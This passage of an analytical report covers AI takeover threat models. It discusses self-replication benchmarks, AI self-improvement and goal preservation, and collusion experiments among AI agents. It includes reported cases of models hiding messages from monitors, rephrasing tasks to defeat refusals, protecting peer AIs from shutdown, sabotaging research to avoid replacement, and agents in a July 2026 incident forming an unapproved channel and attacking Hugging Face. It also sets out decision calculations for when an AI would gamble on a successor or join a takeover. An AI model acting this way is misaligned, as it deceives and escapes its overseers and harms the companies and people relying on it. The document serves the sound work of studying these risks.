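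Covert work by AI models may be less remote than it sounds. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, discussing a 2026 report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, says that rogue activity inside AI companies is now a practical security issue. David Rein, whom METR placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found several that models could exploit if they tried. But he also found the models comically bad at parts of covert work. For example, they often tried to hide messages from the AIs monitoring them by writing in Base64, a standard text encoding that those AIs can read just as easily.

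### Tests up to 2025

In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first widely discussed test of self-replication. They connected two openly available models to software that let the models run commands, then told them to replicate. A model from Meta produced a separate working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and one from Alibaba did so in 90%. The researchers concluded that AI had crossed a "red line".

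Critics replied that the researchers had drawn the line in the wrong place. The models copied their own files within a computer they already controlled, in roughly 30 steps of a kind that language models were known to do well. They did not have to defeat any security or rent a computer, and nobody was trying to stop them. The experiment also had few trials. It did show that AI systems in 2024 could copy and restart a model, but that is the easiest part of the process.

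In April 2025, the UK Institute released RepliBench, which divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and persisting there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. Models at the time struggled to pass cloud companies' identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

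RepliBench scores each task separately, so a model can do well without being able to complete the whole sequence. If replication took eight steps and a model had an 80% chance at each, it would complete all eight only about 17% of the time. The "at least once in ten" measure is also generous, since a failed attempt in the real world might alert someone. Even so, the Institute later reported that success on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

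Over roughly the same period, companies stopped treating the ability as a trigger for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger in its safety policy, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that list in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

### Models that break in and copy

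Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the first test in which a model had to break into a computer before copying anything to it. They gave a model one computer and the address of another, which hosted a website with a deliberate security flaw. The model had to find the flaw, take control of the second computer, copy a model's weights and software onto it, and start the new copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

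Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
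| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, so it succeeded in only 15% of all runs. But rephrasing the task as a contest or a safety test could often overcome a Qwen model's refusal, and anyone with an open model's weights can train it not to refuse.

All three Claude models took control of the second computer in nearly every run, so their failures came mostly at later steps. Opus 4 copied the weights across in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of 37, but could rarely get the new copy to answer. Opus 4.6, which came nine months after Opus 4, did both most of the time.

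Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of the runs it didn't refuse, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. In a separate demonstration, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a computer in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers stopped it.

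Each copy in that chain carried on because the previous one had passed along the original written instruction, so the goal was in the text rather than the weights. In the scenario, however, the goal comes from training. If Opus 4.6 had a goal of its own and installed Qwen with instructions to pursue it, Qwen would have the goal only as an instruction, which it might misunderstand or refuse. To reproduce an AI that has the goal itself, Opus would need its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on guarded computers.

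The targets were also easy. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* cites an outside security expert who pointed out that the researchers had planted the vulnerabilities for the models to find. Air and colleagues say the same, and add that real companies have defences that the test targets lacked and rarely leave login details where these models found them. The researchers also told each model which computer to attack. They think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding computers that have suitable chips and that a model can reach and break into, but they did not test this.

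Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer. The description is good but not very reassuring, because an ordinary worm relies on flaws its author knew about, whereas these models found the flaws themselves and worked out how to install the copy.

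### Anthropic's warning about cheap devices

If computers with powerful chips are scarce, a replicating AI might use weaker computers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) warned in October that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They ran three main experiments.

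In one, a model with 9 billion parameters tried to get a model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. In another, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second. At that speed, a 300-word answer would take roughly 17 minutes.

The third experiment, described in the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), tested whether a model could spread across a closed network of eight cloud machines imitating Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, reached all eight in four out of five trials. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the model reached seven in the other trial. The article also reports that letting each generation pass its troubleshooting notes to the next raised the success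 rate at installing a model from 45% to as much as 84%.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. His first two objections are strong. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it, and it spread a different model with 8 billion parameters. The devices also had an open connection that required no login. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that this makes the result an upper bound on success in the real world, and they write, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

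Their forecast depends on small models catching up. Models of up to 30 billion parameters can already do many of the individual steps, but make mistakes when combining them. If these models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, which they call a rough estimate. Fitting a capable model onto a cheap device is a further problem. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory. He gave it a list of three devices it could control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A version four times the size would not fit in the computer's spare memory.

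Even a successful replicator of this kind would gain much more protection against shutdown than capacity to do work. It would have no central point to switch off, though Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double. According to 华尔街见闻, they estimate that two million hijacked TV boxes, about as many as one real criminal network infected at its peak, would supply only as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips. An AI company has many thousands of such chips. A small model could make itself very hard to remove this way, but a human-level AI would need much better computers to run a workforce of copies, and it would have to get its own weights out first. None of these experiments tested whether a model could steal a company's guarded weights, or whether its copies could survive a determined effort to remove them.

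## Becoming more intelligent as a means to other goals

Copies give an AI more workers, but every copy has the same abilities as the original. A more capable AI might succeed at a task that no number of copies could manage, such as stealing a company's guarded weights. Bostrom calls this "cognitive enhancement" and expects many kinds of agent to want it, because better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever they are about. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and predicts that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

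Bostrom's own claim is more cautious, because intelligence takes resources and some agents don't need more of it. He gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An AI whose only goal is to keep a bank's software running might have little use for more intelligence once it can do the job. Bostrom expects an agent to put a very high value on becoming more intelligent in one special case, when its goals have almost no upper limit and it has a chance of becoming the first superintelligence and shaping the future as it likes.

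### Three ways to gain ability

An AI can think for longer about each problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on AI research tasks by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model started writing down numerical predictions before it saw the results and listing conditions for abandoning an experiment early. It became about 1.38 times as efficient with the computing power it used for experiments, but the 95% interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped at all. Each run also cost 53% more.

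An AI can also improve the software around its weights, such as the program that gives it tools and stores its notes. Jaffe and Sherburn changed their software slightly to make better use of stored computation. This cut the cost of running the model that designed the experiments to about a fifth, and the model performed just as well. An AI with a fixed budget could spend such savings on running more copies of itself or on more thinking.

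The third way is to train a successor, either by building a new model or by training the existing weights further. New models have brought very large gains. On Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of research efficiency, Opus 5.5 scores about 85 times as high as GPT-4 did in 2023. An AI that never trained a successor would give up gains on this scale.

### The AI's own alignment problem

More thinking and better software don't change an AI's weights, so it keeps the goals it learned in training. A successor has different weights and may have learned different goals. Getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend is called the alignment problem. Developers face it with every model they train, and an AI that trained a successor would face it too.

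The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AI systems have a strong reason not to improve themselves, because a more capable successor might not share their goals. He imagines an AI whose developers rewarded it for making paperclips. It learned to make them by bending metal and came to value the bending itself. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, earns large rewards for doing so and comes to value casting. The developers would call this an improvement, but it is a disaster for the first AI, because a more capable rival now wants the same metal for something else. The first AI can't write its real goal into the successor, because nobody knows how to find a learned goal among billions of parameters.

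Salib thinks that an AI's decision about whether to improve AI would depend on the order in which it gained three abilities: improving AI, recognising that an improved AI might threaten it, and aligning an improved AI with itself. An AI that could already align a successor would have no reason to fear it. One that could improve AI but did not yet see the danger would keep doing so until it did. Salib expects AIs to recognise the danger first, then learn to improve AI, and solve alignment last, because these seem to get harder in that order. Most people can understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, "at least if the AIs have any say", progress will level off at roughly human ability.

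The economist Joshua Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had reached a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, any agent can take everything a weaker one owns, and a paperclip AI starts with no strength. Gans assumes that the AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain strength it needs one whose goal is to accumulate power.

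If the paperclip AI switched on this power-seeker, the power-seeker would become stronger than its creator and use every resource to get stronger still, leaving none for paperclips. The paperclip AI can make at least a few clips without the power-seeker, so it leaves it off. It would still switch on AIs that specialise in research, because they have no strength and it could withhold resources from them. These research AIs would have the same reason as their creator not to switch on a power-seeker. So the AIs in Gans's model get better at making paperclips, but they have to trade for their materials.

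Gans's result depends on the paperclip AI being certain to lose everything. A real AI would face only some chance that its successor would have different goals, and it might accept that chance if the successor could achieve enough. Salib's argument has the same gap. He shows that self-improvement would be risky for an AI, but people often take risks when the rewards are large.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

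Let N be how much of its goal an AI would achieve with no successor, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let S be how much it would achieve with a successor that shared its goal, and D how much with a successor whose goals were different. If q is the chance that the goals differ, training the successor is worth (1 − q)S + qD to the AI on average. This is more than N only when

q < (S − N)/(S − D).

The table applies this to the bank, research and paperclip AIs from the discussion of takeover, assuming that a successor with different goals would leave the AI with nothing (D = 0). The numbers are illustrative.

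| AI | No successor (N) | Successor with the same goal (S) | Highest risk worth taking (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank AI | 0.95 | 1 | 5% |
| Research AI | 0.6 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Paperclip AI | 0.001 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Bank AI whose developers are about to retrain it | 0.05 | 1 | 95% |

The bank AI behaves as Salib predicts. It already has nearly everything it wants, so it should refuse to train a successor unless it is more than 95% sure that their goals would match. The paperclip AI has almost nothing to lose, so it should train one even if their goals probably wouldn't match. Unlike the bank AI, it would attempt a takeover even with a very small chance of success, so Salib's argument is least reassuring about the AIs that people have most reason to fear.

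A successor with different goals might still be of some use to its creator. If it left the research AI with 0.3, the highest risk worth taking would rise from 33% to 50%. The risk accumulates with repeated improvement. If each new generation had a 10% chance of losing the original goal, the chance of keeping it through five generations would be about 59% (0.9^5). The runaway process that Good described would need many generations, so an AI that cared about its goal would need a reliable way to pass that goal on.

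The last row of the table shows why an AI might gamble on building a successor. If people are going to retrain or replace it anyway, refusing won't preserve its goal, because humans will choose how its successor is trained. Salib recognises that people stop running old models when they have better ones, and suggests that AIs might therefore hold back human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. This would slow AI progress, but it wouldn't be good news, because the AIs would be secretly sabotaging the companies that run them.

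Without this threat, even the paperclip AI might do better to wait and work on alignment until the odds improved. Newer models would soon follow the current ones. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, according to Faisal (2026) in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

### Could an AI avoid the risk?

An AI might be able to solve its own alignment problem. It would only have to make a successor share its goal, whatever that goal was, and any reliable method that developers found for choosing a model's goals would probably work for the AI too. It could also train small successors and test them before trusting a large one. But a successor might behave well in every test and still have a different goal, a difficulty that developers also face with their models. Salib replies that a human-level AI would find alignment roughly as hard as people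 do, so people would have a fair chance of solving it first. If the AI solved it first, its solution would not protect people, since the successor would share the AI's goals and not humanity's.

Improving without any training looks easier. VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem* acknowledges that Gans's optimistic conclusion fails if AIs can improve without rewriting themselves. Salib discusses one such case, in which an AI runs on faster hardware. He accepts that the risk to the AI would be fairly low, but thinks it might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice. He also suspects that an AI running much faster might develop new priorities. But an AI can rent faster chips without building a factory, and his objection hardly applies to better software or longer thinking. It is unclear how much these would improve a human-level AI, but they might be enough for it to find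 a safer way of training a successor.

Some AIs might not care what goals their successors have. Salib's argument depends on the assumption that an AI tries to preserve its goals, and philosophers dispute whether rationality requires this. An AI trained to complete whatever task it receives might build a better model simply because someone asked. If some AIs refused to improve themselves, those that didn't refuse would soon be more capable.

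### Research needs chips as well as researchers

Even an AI that was willing to improve itself might lack the computing power. Researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and 10,000 chips for experiments, or ten per researcher. If it adds 100,000 AIs that do research but no chips, each researcher has about a tenth of a chip, and the company will have far more ideas than it can test. The company also needs chips to run the AIs, and it can't use those chips for experiments at the same time.

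This limit would be much tighter for a few copies outside a laboratory. Suppose that training a leading model takes 20,000 chips for 60 days, which is at the low end of what companies use. A group with 100 chips would need about 33 years to do the same computing. If it made training 2.3 times as efficient, it would still need about 14 years. It could train the existing weights further on a narrow skill with much less computing, or work on its software, but it could not repeat the sort of advance companies make with each new generation of models.

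Better judgement can partly make up for a shortage of chips, since a researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments that had already taken place. The models closed about half the gap between the error of a crude method, which assumes that the next score will be the same as the last one, and an estimate of the unavoidable error due to chance. If progress continues at the same rate, future models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. An AI would then need fewer chips for experiments, but it would still need chips to train the final model.

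### AI research by AI in late 2026

*TasteVal* is the most direct test of how well AI systems use scarce computing power for research. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including some on choosing training data and making models resist manipulation. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and it was the same for every model so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each run could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours.

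They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. They compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If a model reached a given score in 20 hours and the best expert needed 40, the model was twice as efficient. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. On the other seven, it averaged 2.3 times the best experts' efficiency, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

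The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas it used to double every 14 months. Their final results, measured by the score at the end of the full 40 hours, have improved at a steady rate since 2023, doubling about every 14.6 months. So models are rapidly getting faster at reaching an expert's result, but their progress beyond it is much slower. A runaway process would require an AI to keep improving its final results as well as its speed.

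Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Many combined or modified known methods, but none contained a major component that was new to the literature. This is only weak evidence that the models couldn't invent one, because the human experts' submissions didn't contain one either. The humans and models differed more clearly in how they treated chance results. The strongest human researchers first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. An AI improving itself without supervision could waste a lot of scarce computing power on changes that only appeared to help by chance.

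The tasks were also more clearly defined than real research. Each came with a quick, reliable score of how well the model was doing. When the researchers withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth studying, an ability that is hard to measure. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's answers about which proposal is better only 77% of the time.

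Evidence about the work of a whole laboratory is less precise. In an interview on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (Faisal, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Faisal writes that AI now helps with jobs such as designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and debugging, but that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs on its own.

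This is an executive's judgement about what caused his own company's progress, and outsiders can't easily check it. The quick run of Gemini 4 releases doesn't prove him right either. Faisal reports that the four models balance speed and depth differently, so they may be versions of a single advance rather than four rounds of self-improvement.

People directed the work in both cases. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks, and Kavukcuoglu stressed that people will keep oversight of the process at Google. Neither case tests whether an AI would try to improve itself unasked, or whether it could do so using only chips it could rent or steal. But an AI that wanted a more capable successor might not need to escape, because companies are already asking AI systems to help build one. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents control part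 of the computing power Google uses to develop the next Gemini models. A misaligned agent in that position would have far better equipment than an escaped copy, and its main difficulty would be influencing the successor's goals without anyone noticing.

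## Whether separate AI systems would act together

A single misaligned agent inside an AI company could do a lot of damage, but it could hardly take over the world alone. A takeover would require many copies to work together, perhaps with AI systems from rival companies. They would need compatible goals and some way to communicate. Each would have to trust the others not to back out or inform on it. They would also have to agree on when to act, since one copy that moved too early could expose the rest.

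### Shared goals and indexical goals

Copies of one model start with the same learned goals, an advantage no human conspiracy has had. If their shared goal were to fill the world with paperclips, a copy might even let people switch it off if that helped the others achieve it.

Karnofsky thinks that AIs from different developers might also find it natural to work together. When a reader of his 2022 essay asked why AIs would coordinate, he replied that there was no clear answer, but that if developers build them all by very similar processes, there is a reasonably high chance that they would share many goals or find each other easier to work with than humans. They would probably resemble each other in many ways more than they resemble us. That is plausible, but similar agents can still want incompatible things, as when two people with nearly identical ambitions compete for the same job.

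Even identical copies of a model could become rivals in this way if their goals are indexical, meaning that each copy's goal refers to itself. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* gives examples of goals that training might produce, such as getting high reward on the current episode (the model's present attempt at a task) or being deployed by the developer. Copies could share the goal of deployment if that means the developer uses their weights, but copies that each seek reward on their own episode would have different goals.

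Nobody knows which of these goals training would produce. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, thinks the most likely goal is reward on the current episode. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, favours this goal, particularly when models train alongside other agents. But Anders also thinks models may start out with the goal of reward for every copy that shares their weights, and that goals reaching beyond the episode might survive if models learn to protect them during training.

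The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke says that much current training pushes copies of a model towards shared goals. An agent often hands parts of a job to copies of itself, or continues a long job from a summary of its earlier work, which gives it a reason to identify with the other copies. Meinke expects this kind of training to be much more common than training in which agents compete. Meinke also cites an experiment in which a model that had learned to value reward sabotaged research on preventing cheating so that future copies could get reward easily.

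If Anders is right about the most likely goal, the copies would also care too little about the distant future to attempt a takeover, no matter how well they cooperated.

### Choosing alike

Copies with indexical goals might still cooperate if each expected the others to decide as it does. Suppose two copies can each cooperate or betray the other. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both betray, they get 1 each. If only one betrays, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each copy earns one more point by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

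A copy might reason that the other copy has the same weights and faces the same problem, and so will probably reach the same answer. Let b be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one does, and suppose that the other copy always betrays if this one does. Cooperating is then worth 2b on average and betraying is worth 1, so cooperating is better when b is more than 1/2. Evidential decision theory supports this reasoning, because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of a choice. It recommends betraying even an exact copy, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

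Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on this problem. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level. Six models always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

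The models' written reasoning was mostly about getting the best result for themselves, so this kind of cooperation doesn't need shared goals. It may also become more common. Kundu and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which more capable models were more favourable to evidential reasoning.

But cooperation became much harder with more than two players, and a takeover would involve many more. Some models also cooperated because of a similarity score based on random coin tosses, which suggests they were responding to the word "similarity" rather than reasoning carefully about the other player. Someone could manipulate them with a fake score.

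Without a mention of similarity, all the models except GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 16% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 95% for GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds a similar pattern in games where players contribute to a common fund. Better reasoning doesn't automatically make AIs cooperate with each other, at least when each plays for its own points.

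The copies would also have to choose the same moment to act, perhaps without sending messages that people could read. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players win only if they pick the same option without communicating. If two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, they have a 1% chance of matching. But people often succeed because they choose numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100.

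Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that they often did as well as people or better, and that models from the same family matched each other more often. But people clearly did better on one of the two main sets of questions, and extra reasoning didn't help the models. One model often reasoned at length and then picked the first option, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Choosing when to start a revolt would be harder than any of these games, because each copy would see different evidence about whether the time was right.

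### Same weights, different instructions

Copies of a model with the same weights can behave very differently, because their behaviour also depends on their instructions and on what they have read during their current task. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on maths problems, and some cheated while others did not.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models an unfair advantage in four-player games. A model could accept either a private message channel or secret hints, then choose a partner to share it with. The tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The models were told that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, but 10 of the 12 still accepted at least 98% of the time.

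Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every one of these offers. But when the researchers described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted them 58% and 90% of the time. When the offer raised ethical concerns instead, the larger models accepted it at most 16% of the time, with one exception. So two copies of the same model might give a conspirator opposite answers because a few words in the request differed. This isn't much protection, though, since the conspirator could choose the wording that works best.

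Zeng and Rudzicz also tested how four small models used the tools. In a card game where players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs, partners' challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7% when they had a private channel, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32. They used most of their messages to reveal their cards, choose targets and promise not to challenge each other.

However, cheating at cards is very different from helping to overthrow humanity, and the researchers had supplied the channel and told the models to win. Without the instruction to maximise their score, GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, but it accepted the hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%.

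### Would AIs side with each other against people?

AIs from rival developers don't share weights, and they may misjudge each other. When GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts to form an alliance succeeded. In a real conspiracy, an AI that refused could also report the one that invited it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers and generations differ in how they cooperate.

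A rival AI might also get a better offer from humans. Suppose company A's AI invites company B's AI to join a takeover and promises it half of everything, which would achieve half of its goal. B's AI thinks the takeover has a 50% chance of succeeding, and that A's AI would then be 50% likely to keep its promise. If achieving its whole goal is worth 1, and a failed takeover or a broken promise would leave it with nothing, joining is worth 0.125 to it on average (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If people offer it something worth 0.2 for exposing the plan, and it thinks there is a 70% chance they will keep their word, informing is worth 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2), so it should take their offer.

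Redwood Research expects many misaligned AIs to care about themselves in particular, or to be unsure what they would value on reflection and therefore whether other AIs would share their goals. Such AIs would have less reason to rely on each other and more reason to consider a deal with people. But people would not agree to anything that would tempt the paperclip AI. A copy that informed on its own model might also gain little, since the developer would probably retrain or retire every copy, including the informer. People would need to offer the copy something it valued, and it would have to believe them.

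Some models protect other AIs from people. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* is a replication of work by Potter and colleagues, who found that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI. In some tests, a model has to grade the other AI's work, and an honest grade would get that AI shut down. In others, the model has to clear or move files on a server that holds the other AI's weights. The model's records include a score for how far it can trust the other AI, which is 9.5 out of 10 for a good colleague, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for a bad one. The researchers check whether the model inflates the grade, disables the shutdown mechanism, behaves honestly only when someone is watching, or moves the weights to safety against instructions.

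The replication covered five models and mostly confirmed that they do more to protect good colleagues. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The models' misbehaviour often seemed deliberate. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning both noted the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

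The replication also included a version in which the colleague was a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, protection of the human did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against the idea that AIs are loyal to each other because they are AIs. The models might instead protect anyone they have worked well with, including people. But the experiments don't show why the models behaved this way, and another AI did some of the scoring. Several agents protecting each other from shutdown would still be a problem, even if they would do the same for a person.

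### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

The researcher Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent AIs from colluding even if they can't trust any individual AI. He made this argument about systems that answer questions in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and republished it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists conditions that help collusion and opposite conditions that disrupt it.

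| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| It can succeed even if some refuse | It fails unless everyone joins |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any two of them can communicate | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see what others do | Each makes one decision and sees little of the others |
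| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Drexler proposes having several different systems suggest answers while others compete to find faults in those answers. Any one of these critics could expose a deception. He points out that developers have reasons besides safety to build systems this way, because competing proposals and independent checks produce better answers.

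The company in the scenario does nearly the opposite of what Drexler proposes. It runs many copies of one model, lets them communicate, and gives them jobs that last for days. Real companies have ordinary reasons to do the same, since they want to use their best model for everything. So Drexler shows how a developer could make collusion much harder, but not that developers will do it. A rule may also not be enough to limit communication, since the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident used a message board that nobody had approved.

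*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of AI agents on shared tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. The researchers gave two agents in each team a private channel, but didn't tell them to favour themselves. With 11 of the 19 models tested, the pair did better relative to the rest of the team than pairs without such a channel.

That count is weak evidence by itself because it includes any improvement, however small, and about half the models would probably have shown one by chance. The pair could also exchange more messages than the others, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the extra messages from the effect of secrecy. When they told the pairs to maximise their joint reward, 15 of the 19 models gained an advantage. Even then, agents often planned in their messages to collude but didn't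 follow through. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both significantly reduced collusion.

The experiment also suggests that a small group can be effective if one of its agents holds a key position. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of agents from ordinary departments. Drexler's scheme would therefore need especially strong checks on agents in such positions.

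Drexler's argument is stronger for the human-level copies in this scenario than for superintelligences. Critics often object that AIs much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate whenever they would all benefit, whatever obstacles people put in their way. That may be true, but human-level AIs would not be much smarter than the people designing the obstacles.

### Keeping the plan secret

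A conspiracy becomes harder to hide as it grows. Suppose each AI copy that knows about a plan has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, perhaps by confessing or making a careless mistake. If these chances are independent, the probability that n copies keep the secret is 0.999^n.

| Copies that know the plan | Chance that it stays secret |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

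The risk of exposure grows with time as well as with the number of copies. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of revealing the secret each day, even ten copies have only about a 3% chance of keeping it for a year.

But copies of one model probably wouldn't be independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model never reveals such plans, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each copy a 1% chance of revealing them. The average risk per copy is still 0.1%, but 1,000 or even 10,000 copies would now all keep the secret about 90% of the time. If the first few copies stay quiet, that is a good sign the rest will too.

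Links between the copies' behaviour can also make a leak more likely. Suppose the company assigns one randomly chosen copy in every 1,000 to look for misconduct, and that copy always reports what it finds. Each copy again has a 0.1% chance of revealing the plan, but a plan that all 1,000 know about is certain to come out. A leak would also be more damaging than in a human conspiracy. If a developer found a question that made one copy confess, it could ask every other copy the same question.

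A small group of AI copies would have some advantages over a large one. Ten copies would send fewer messages for people to find, and they could avoid approaching AIs that might refuse to join. They might also agree more easily on when to act, especially if they had similar instructions and had seen the same evidence. But ten human-level copies can do only a limited amount of work, and recruiting others to do more would make them easier to catch.

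## The July 2026 incident in which 1,200 AI agents organised themselves

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test made a channel to communicate with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. In most experiments on collusion, the researchers provide a private channel themselves and watch what AI systems do with it. About 1,200 of the OpenAI agents found one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

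Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. One is an investigation published by METR and written by its staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The other is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises a longer technical report.

### A test that many agents could not pass

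The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known security flaw. It has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. But the people who built ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be done with the specified flaw, and there were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

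From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough computing power to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to work with other agents. Nearly all the rest were copies of the public model GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards.

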